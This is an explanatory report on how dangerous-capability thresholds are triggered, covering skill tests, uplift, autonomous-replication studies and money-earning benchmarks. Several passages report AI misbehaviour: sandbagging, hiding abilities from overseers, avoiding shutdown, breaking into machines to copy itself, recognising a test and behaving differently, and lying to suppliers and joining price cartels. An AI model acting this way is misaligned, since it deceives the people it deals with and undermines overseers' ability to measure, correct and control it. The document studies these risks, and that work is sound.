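# Outcome measures and component skills as triggers for dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

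## What a capability threshold is and what can trigger it

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place or withhold the system. These thresholds cover abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

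A capability threshold rests on what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if necessary. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it. Karnofsky reserves these commitments for safeguards that are difficult or slow to put in place, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from state-backed thieves. Developers can apply easier safeguards as soon as a risk looks plausible.

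Three company frameworks set the pattern for capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tied levels of capability to increasingly strict safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and now has two thresholds, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, defines "critical capability levels". All three companies expect to revise their frameworks, and the revisions so far have been substantial. Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the thresholds carry recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to follow unilaterally. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after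 a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A safety rule could set its threshold on computing power, risk or capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, compares these options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The computing power that went into a model is easy to count, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. A limit on risk itself, like the permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation, would be closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is a compromise between the two, but a capability threshold has no effect until somebody decides what evidence will count as having reached it.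 That evidence is the trigger, and developers can choose between two quite different kinds, outcome measures and component skills.

### Outcomes, skills and uplift

When someone cooks dinner for eight guests, whether all eight get an edible meal on time is an outcome measure. It covers the end result but not how the cook achieved it. Chopping, seasoning a sauce and judging when a chicken is done are component skills, which a teacher could test separately. If twenty beginners get a cooking app and another twenty use the cookbooks they already own, the app's uplift is the difference between the groups in how many dinners succeed.

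Tests of dangerous AI capabilities divide in the same way. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of industry practice, describes both kinds. A "bottleneck assessment" tests a specific skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A "threat simulation assessment" runs a large part of the scenario from end to end, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous parts. The Forum notes that the line between them is sometimes blurred in practice.

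Uplift studies fall somewhere between the two. They measure an outcome that people and the AI system reach together, so the result also depends on who the participants are, how well they use the model and what the control group had available. Uplift is therefore a natural measure for dangers in which a human attacker takes advice from a model, but a poor one for dangers from a model acting alone. The setting can also make participants seem more capable than a real attacker would be, because the organisers provide a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find unaided.

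How well any of these measures would work as a trigger depends partly on its validity, meaning how closely it tracks the danger it stands for. For example, a multiple-choice virology test measures knowledge, but the danger is that someone will grow a virus.

The model, the testers or the developer could also distort the result. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers might put too little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and training. The developer has a motive to understate the model's abilities, since crossing a threshold is expensive. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing after a year on Anthropic's staff, describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a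 result, but he is judging his own employer.

A trigger also needs to give enough warning time, which is the interval between the trigger firing and the danger becoming real. This interval has to be longer than the safeguards take to build, but it may be zero or even negative. A trigger that fires only after a disaster would be highly valid but too late to be useful. The closer a measure is to the danger itself, the later it tends to fire.

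### The arithmetic of a ten-step task

Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at any other. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, it completes the project with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
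| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If successive models started at 50% skill on each of a project's ten steps and gained five percentage points every three months, a chart of their skill scores would be a straight line. Over the first eighteen months, as the score at each step rises from 50% to 80%, success at the whole project rises from almost nothing to 11%. Over the next nine months it rises to 60%, though the models are improving at the same rate. The slope of the project's success curve is 10*p*⁹, where *p* is the score at each step, so an extra point of skill adds about 0.02 points to the outcome when *p* is 50% and more than 6 points when *p* is 95%.

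Each kind of measure is therefore uninformative at one end of the ability range. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the whole project about six times in a thousand. A tester who ran the project twenty times would most likely see twenty failures, and could not tell this model from one with no ability at all. At high success rates, the skill tests have the problem. A rise from 95% to 99% per step is hard to distinguish from luck on a test of a hundred questions, yet it raises the success rate for the whole project from 60% to 90%. By then the skill tests are close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that testers can no longer use a test to tell them apart or rule anything out.

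The same arithmetic applies to uplift. If a model raises a novice's chance of success at each of ten steps from 60% to 80%, the chance of finishing rises about eighteenfold, but about nine in ten novices with the model still fail. Whether that effect is large depends on whether one measures the ratio or the difference. For a weapon that could kill a great many people and has many potential users, the ratio deserves more attention than it might get in a trial of ordinary size.

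The assumptions are crude, and relaxing them changes the results considerably. If the model notices when a step has failed and can retry it once, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step and from 11% to 66% for the whole task, as the table's last column shows. Repeating the entire project also helps, since a model that finishes 11% of its runs has about a 90% chance of finishing at least one of twenty runs. A model with a low success rate therefore already poses most of the danger of a reliable one if a single success is enough and failures have no consequences, but not if a failure uses up scarce material or alerts the police.

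Steps also depend on one another. Suppose a model has a 95% success rate at each step in half of all ten-step projects and 65% in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 80%, but it now completes 31% of projects instead of 11%, because its failed steps are concentrated in fewer projects. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. An unnoticed error at step two may ruin step nine, and a skill test that starts every step from a clean state will miss this.

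The assumption that matters most in practice may be that the model works alone. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps and 20% of the time at the tenth has an average score of 87.5%, but it completes only 13% of projects. If a person takes over the tenth step and succeeds 95% of the time, the pair completes 60%. An average over skills hides the weak step, and an outcome test of the model alone doesn't show how little help it needs. The helper could also be another AI system. The Frontier Model Forum describes a model that is good at ideas and bad at implementation, used alongside another with the opposite strengths. Each would fail an assessment that the two could pass together.

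### What a failed test can prove

A major advantage of skill tests is that they can rule out a danger without any further testing. If a project is impossible without a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot carry out the project. Passing the test doesn't show that the model can carry out the project, because one necessary skill may not be enough.

Company frameworks have relied heavily on showing that models lack dangerous capabilities. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) points out that they implicitly rest on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do what the threshold describes. While models were weak, this argument was quick to test and fairly convincing. Automated question sets take days to run, and a model that did badly on easy questions was far from the threshold on almost any interpretation of it.

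The argument depends on three premises. The first is that the skill is necessary, and experts can be wrong about that. Many regard coming up with ideas as a bottleneck in the design of new biological threats, but as the Forum notes, a model that is bad at ideas might still help in ways that nobody tested. The second is that the failure reflects a real inability. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, because the testers elicited it poorly, or because a tool it needed had not been released yet. Developers try to address this by testing versions of the model with fewer refusals and by leaving a margin for better techniques. The third is that nobody else can supply what the model lacks, and the ten-step example showed that this assumption is fragile.

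When a model passes a test, the developer can no longer use the result as reassurance, but it still has no proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes this situation in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company had already turned on its stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025.

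In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which meant it could no longer argue that the model lacked that capability. By September 1 it had run more evaluations and found that, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. It published this finding in *Path to Astra*. A policy has to specify whether safeguards are triggered when a developer can't rule out a capability or only when it finds that the model has it. Acting at the first point gives the developer more time but causes some false alarms.

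Outcome tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If novices with a model succeed at a realistic simulation and novices without it do not, that is strong evidence of danger, regardless of which skills are thought to be bottlenecks. A null result is weaker evidence. The Forum advises caution in reading such results because the trial may have been too small, or the attackers might have done better in a slightly different scenario. In principle, the two kinds of test complement each other fairly well, with skill tests used first to rule out danger from weak models and outcome tests then used to show that strong ones are dangerous. The disagreement is over where in that sequence the trigger should be.

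### Limit evaluations and precursor capabilities

Karnofsky proposes that every threshold have a limit evaluation, the hardest test of the dangerous capability that could in principle be run within a year or so. For biological weapons, this might mean having amateurs use a model to attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, and comparing them with a control group without one. For cyberattacks, he suggests that people typical of the staff of a middling state programme use the model to try to break into consenting organisations as skilfully as the best intelligence services would. Such tests would rarely be run, and serve mainly as a target for designing cheaper ones. A team can use any cheaper test that it can argue is a prerequisite for passing the limit evaluation. Failing the cheaper test is then good evidence that a model would also fail the limit evaluation.

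A model that passes the limit evaluation might still lack the capability, because a controlled test always differs from real-world conditions. But the developer would have no practical way left to find out, and Karnofsky argues that it should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. This is a sensible way to handle the remaining uncertainty, because everyone can see in advance which test result would require that assumption. It also gives a definite meaning to phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's early wording, which two honest evaluators could easily interpret differently.

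End-to-end studies are so expensive that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, and it suggests running them periodically to gauge the overall risk. Anthropic, which supported a long laboratory trial, also found that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Even a quick result would arrive late, because models pass a test this close to the danger only when the danger is near. Early warning therefore has to come from cheaper tests of prerequisite skills, which saturate first.

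Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, the month after the essay appeared. His financial interest is relevant because a trigger based on the hardest test burdens a developer less than one based on early signs, but it doesn't affect whether the argument for limit evaluations is sound.

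Pistillo and Stix (2024) work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, they propose breaking each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", lesser abilities without which the final one is impossible. They borrow the approach from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents unfold. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and a knowledge of mechanisms. These in turn require hand-eye coordination and, most basically, the ability to see or feel the vault. Arranged in causal order, these abilities form a gradient that leads up to a red line.

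Pistillo and Stix's worked example for AI is scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A model must be able to reason that others can affect it before it can work out that it needs to undermine its overseers. More advanced precursors are hiding its abilities and then continuing to hide them under close supervision. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests detect it, before the model is released. Pistillo later proposed replacing the existing capability levels with standardised precursors as triggers for safeguards. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) lists earlier warning and common warning signs for all developers among the benefits.

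The main strength of this approach is warning time. Narrow abilities are also easier to define than "meaningful" assistance, so outsiders could more readily check whether a company had kept its word. But these abilities are a less valid measure of danger. Hand-eye coordination is a precursor to both burglary and surgery, and developers deliberately build most of the abilities low on any such gradient because customers want them. If those abilities trigger costly safeguards, nearly every useful model will require them. As the vault example shows, the gradient also puts precursors in order without measuring the distance between them. When a model has reached the sixth of eight precursors, the last two could be a month or five years away, and the ten-step arithmetic is a reason to expect that the final stretch could go quickly.

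Pistillo concedes that understanding of AI capabilities may be too limited for a complete list of precursors, that experts may never agree on one, and that an international standard typically takes about three years to write. He proposes starting with whatever experts do agree on, through a quicker forum such as the industry's own. That seems right for reporting, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call. It is less persuasive for a trigger that could halt a product, because a precursor missing from the list would go unwatched and one included by mistake could cause an expensive, unnecessary halt.

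Karnofsky's easily tested prerequisites and Apollo's precursors are the same sort of test, and a developer could run one set for both purposes. Karnofsky treats a pass as a reason to run a harder test, while Pistillo holds that it can be reason enough to act. How much this difference matters depends on how wide the gap is between the point where a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe and the point where it can show that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky has since concluded that this gap is much wider than he had supposed. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its stricter biological safeguards, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to protect the public and late enough to persuade governments.

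## Autonomous replication: whole tasks and their parts

An AI system can replicate autonomously if it can obtain computers, copy itself onto them and keep running without its developer's help. Computer worms already spread between machines on their own, but a worm can only use the methods its author programmed. A model could also earn money, look for new computers and change its plans when something blocked it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but once the model has spread, somebody has to find and disable every copy to stop it.

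Autonomous replication was the first dangerous capability for which researchers built both skill tests and whole-task tests. The usual definition comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that a self-replicating system must do unaided. It has to make money, for example through freelance work or crime, and spend it on computing power; install its own weights and supporting software on new machines; improve itself; and recognise when a plan has failed and try another.

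The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if the weights had already leaked. They also wanted to watch for this ability because it makes estimates of every other danger less reliable. A tester can judge what one copy of a model might do in a few hours, but it is much harder to judge what a million copies might do over several years if they could spend their earnings on more computers and train themselves further. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

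### The 2023 tasks and the trigger built on them

Kinniment and colleagues wrote twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. Other tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open language model on a rented server. They gave each task to four agents, three built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. Each agent had software that let its model run commands and browse the web. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world. They also overwrote the models' refusals, because the aim was to measure ability rather than willingness.

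Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the four easiest tasks. The agents often made sensible plans but couldn't recover when something went wrong. They repeated failed commands, misread error messages and invented results. One agent was asked to make sure its own software would always restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut that software down if the software had been running on the machine.

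Kinniment and colleagues deliberately made the tasks easier than real-world replication. They reasoned that an agent capable of replicating would solve most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from replicating. This argument was convincing for the agents they tested, but much weaker for the same models with better tools or more training. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although none of that further training was aimed at replication. Without tests during training, Kinniment and colleagues would not rule out that the next generation of models could replicate.

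Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, made this kind of evidence a trigger. A model with various precursors of autonomous replication would count as ASL-3, the level at which the company's stricter safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from that October, replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". According to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, a model reached the checkpoint when it could do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic then had to evaluate the model more thoroughly but did not have to add safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 3.0, of 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI once treated self-replication as a critical risk,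 but the second version of its framework moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release.

Anthropic's reasons are not entirely clear. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter found it unsettling that the company had changed the threshold without explaining why. Anthropic presented long software tasks as a step towards both replication and automated AI research, so it may have expected a general test of autonomy to detect replication as well. Its later autonomy thresholds concern research, and in March 2025 it split its research threshold into two levels, the full automation of entry-level research work and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company may also have found that a trigger based on precursors is met too early.

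But a model can be good at long coding tasks and still be unable to open a bank account or hide from a system administrator, so the checkpoint is at best an indirect measure of replication. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only some company policies cover autonomous replication. Magic, a developer of coding models, lists it among four main threats, while the Anthropic and OpenAI policies then in force left it out.

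### Milestones and expert help

Most of the failures in METR's trial would look identical under a pass-or-fail score, though the agents failed at very different points. On the wallet task, an agent that created a wallet but couldn't work out how to access its credentials came much closer to success than one that got stuck on a single failing command.

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on a similar set of tasks, using a finer method that divided each task into milestones. When a model got stuck, a human expert helped it past that step so the testers could see how it handled the rest. The tasks included renting a machine from Google's cloud service and installing an open model on it. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that Gemini could accomplish only a few of the key steps.

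The amount of help a model needs can serve as a score. Suppose two models both fail a task that takes forty actions. The first needs an expert at one point, to choose the best of eight actions the model suggests. That choice carries three bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers can identify one option in eight. The second model needs the same help at twenty points, or sixty bits in all. If each model chose at random instead, the first would still succeed about one time in eight, and the second almost never. Both models get zero on a pass-or-fail score, but the first could succeed with a few retries or the help of one knowledgeable accomplice.

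The amount of expert help a model needs to finish a task is a good but imperfect early indicator. It shows how far the model is from finishing alone, but not how soon a later model will be able to. The score also depends on the expert, since one may give a small hint where another takes over completely. Expert corrections also keep the model from having to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, as do skill tests that give it a clean start at each step.

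### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, broke replication into parts more systematically in RepliBench, a benchmark it published in 2025. Its twenty families of tasks cover four domains: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing the model on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on fifteen of the families.

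That figure counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would reach 50% by this standard, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. The standard is too generous for steps where a failed attempt has consequences, such as a closed account.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on eleven of the twenty evaluations rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them. By the same arithmetic as in the ten-step project, even a model that succeeded 60% of the time at every stage would get through all four only 13% of the time.

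A model can also score well in a domain but be weak at one step within it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, includes RepliBench results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power. But it cites cloud providers' identity checks as one step that models could not yet complete reliably. AISI cautions that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that a real attempt would require a model to perform several in sequence undetected.

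RepliBench has worked fairly well as a source of warning, though. Its scores climbed for two years while replication in the real world remained unlikely, and they showed which skills models still lacked. But it doesn't set a score at which a developer should act. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how 60% on the simplified tasks translates into success on the real ones.

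### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University tested the whole copying process and reached much more alarming conclusions. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that systems built on two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, could already replicate themselves. The following March, they extended the experiment to 32 systems, each with ten attempts, and 11 succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of attempts, and one model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in 30%.

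Pan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the system produced a separate, working copy of itself that answered a greeting. They gave the systems no instructions on how to do this and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. The systems had to explore their own files, work out what was missing and fix errors. METR's agents had mostly lacked these abilities in 2023.

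But the experiment left out most of the difficulties of replicating outside a laboratory. The prompt contained the credentials for the new machine, so the system only had to log in. That machine was a container (a lightweight virtual computer) on the same physical server, with a suitable graphics processor. The model's weights were already in a local folder. The systems did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or get past any security, and nobody tried to find or delete the copies. In separate trials, some systems avoided a shutdown, but Pan and colleagues had told them to avoid being terminated. In terms of METR's definition, the main experiment tested installation and, to some extent, the ability to recover from failure.

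Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had failed to bring out their models' full abilities, since weaker models succeeded in the Fudan test. That is possible, but the companies had not published enough about the software they used for anyone to check. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Google DeepMind's required a model to use a real cloud service, for example, while Fudan's used a simplified login system on a local network. The gap in results may reflect the tasks as much as the effort put into bringing out the models' abilities.

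Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, took RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to replicate and the Fudan experiments as weak evidence for it, and rated the overall case as "speculative". They also note that RepliBench tests breadth and the Fudan work tests depth. This makes the conflict smaller than their rating implies. A model can be able to copy itself onto a computer it has been given but unable to get or keep one of its own. The findings seem to disagree only because both abilities are called "self-replication", and each was probably right about the models of early 2025.

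### Results in 2026

The review by Uuk and colleagues covers models only up to mid-2025, and the strongest evidence is newer. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that removed one of Fudan's main simplifications. The agent had no credentials for the new machine and had to break into it before copying a model there. The newest models did far better than those released a few months earlier.

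| Model | Released | Runs without refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

These models run only on their developers' servers and could not copy their own weights, so they copied an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Several Qwen models copied themselves. The best, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of runs on a single graphics processor. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started this model on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to the United States, the copy there spread to Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

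The outcome measure in the table rose late, which matters if it is to serve as a trigger. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs, and a successor released four months later succeeded in a third of its runs, so a developer that watched only the final result would have had almost no warning. The milestones rose earlier, since even the models that never produced a working copy often broke into the target. But they poorly predicted which model would produce a working copy most often. One Qwen model gained full control of the target in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%, while the 27-billion-parameter model gained control in 58% and produced a working copy in 33%.

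The test's design may also have lowered some models' scores. The largest Qwen model gained control in 64% of runs but went on to locate the files it needed to copy in only 26%. The biggest drop came when the agent handed the job to a second agent, an arrangement Air and colleagues chose so that neither would run out of working memory. The Claude and GPT models did the whole job with one agent. A better arrangement might therefore raise the open models' scores without any change to the models.

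Anthropic and OpenAI no longer had replication triggers that these results could have set off. This may have made little practical difference at Anthropic, which had already turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because of concern about biological weapons. OpenAI and developers of open models cannot rely on another concern having already prompted stricter safeguards, and developers of open models cannot switch off copies of a model once they have published its weights.

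The test still falls well short of the full threat. Each target had a single, fairly easy weakness and no other defences, and the researchers had set up every machine with the hardware that a copy would need. The targets' weakness is less reassuring than it was in May, because OpenAI found in September that its Astra model could break into many well-defended systems without human direction. The larger gap is that the test doesn't cover what happens after copying, when people notice the intruder and try to remove it. Two slightly older tests cover part of this problem. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of five tasks, gives separate grades for a model's ability to persist and its ability to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent has deployed. But a human security team would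 adapt instead of following a fixed routine, and a model that could copy itself in an hour might still lose all its copies within a day.

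## Money earned and paid work completed

An AI system that spreads without human help needs to pay for its computers or steal them, so METR's definition of replication starts with making money. The copying experiments at Fudan and Palisade did not test moneymaking. Other researchers have tested it separately, often to learn when AI could run a business or do somebody's job.

Measures of money earned and paid work completed capture different things. A shop's bank balance reflects market income, so it depends on customers, suppliers and rivals as well as on the shopkeeper. A test built from old freelance jobs counts the tasks a model passes, weighted by their price, but nobody pays the model. When experts compare a model's report with a professional's, they judge quality, and no money is involved.

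### Proposals to use money as the yardstick

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed in 2023 testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million. He called this a modern Turing test, after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people mistake it for a human in conversation. The system would have to devise a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product online (Fortune, 2023). Suleyman proposed the test because he cares less about whether a machine is intelligent than about whether it can make "a meaningful impact in the world" (Information Age, *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money*). In a January 2026 version, the system has to make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

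Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that most people would fail this test, and that a simple script for picking mutual funds might do well. The first objection matters little if the test is meant to detect danger, since few people could build a biological weapon either. The second is more serious, because money can come from luck. An agent that staked its whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a tenfold payout would pass 10% of the time. If twenty agents each made a separate bet like this, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. Suleyman's requirement that the agent sell a product rules out casino bets, but a new product can also succeed by luck.

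Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used a sum of money to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a contract. Their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but as the programmer Simon Willison points out, a contract needs a more concrete definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

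The definition lasted until October 2025, when the companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* calls the old profit figure "somewhat arbitrary", but adds that the companies disclosed neither the panel's members nor how they would choose them. In April 2026 they dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence that runs through 2032 and no longer depends on AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The clause allocated commercial rights and had nothing to do with safety, but the people drafting it had the same problem as anyone setting a capability threshold. They could use a profit figure, which was clear but very far off, or a panel, which could act sooner but whose decision nobody outside could predict.

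### Simulated shops and real ones

In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in business, released Vending-Bench, which puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The best early models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. According to Steel, a site that catalogues agent benchmarks, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Steel also says the benchmark tests the ability to acquire capital, which matters in some scenarios of dangerous AI.

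That November, Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

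When Vending-Bench 2 launched, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. The record has risen almost linearly, by about $820 a month. This is much steadier than the ten-step arithmetic would suggest for a whole task, because a bank balance gives partial credit, and a model that does half the job well still sells some drinks. Such a measure can therefore give more warning than one that records only success or failure. Scores can also rise much further, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

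Individual models' scores are much less orderly than the trend in the record. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. Claude Fable 5.1, from a more powerful line of models, made only $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains why in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were staged, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

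Some of the differences in earnings come from how willing models are to lie or collude. Andon Labs found Opus 5.5 telling a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was really paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was more honest than its predecessors and earned less. But honesty doesn't always lower earnings, since GPT-6 Astra holds the record and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

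Real shops have been harder to run. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It could find suppliers and take requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. A second phase went better, but by then Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, more tools, new instructions and additional agents with their own roles. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the results cannot show which of these changes helped. A similar AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had a second AI agent as its chief executive. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

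Other real AI-run businesses have found plenty of customers. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it gave an agent called Mona a lease and a budget for a café in Stockholm, and early trade was brisk, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But high sales don't necessarily mean a profit. People who work in AI may also buy from such a shop partly because an AI runs it, and some of Mona's customers presumably came for the same reason.

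Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, is the closest thing yet to Suleyman's test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, card payments, web hosting and email. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
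|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won because it spent the least. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable course, a conclusion that 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was correct under the contest's rules, because an agent that never started would have beaten all three. In the vending simulation, a daily fee bankrupts an agent that does nothing, so even a small rule can determine whether a measure of income rewards enterprise or caution.

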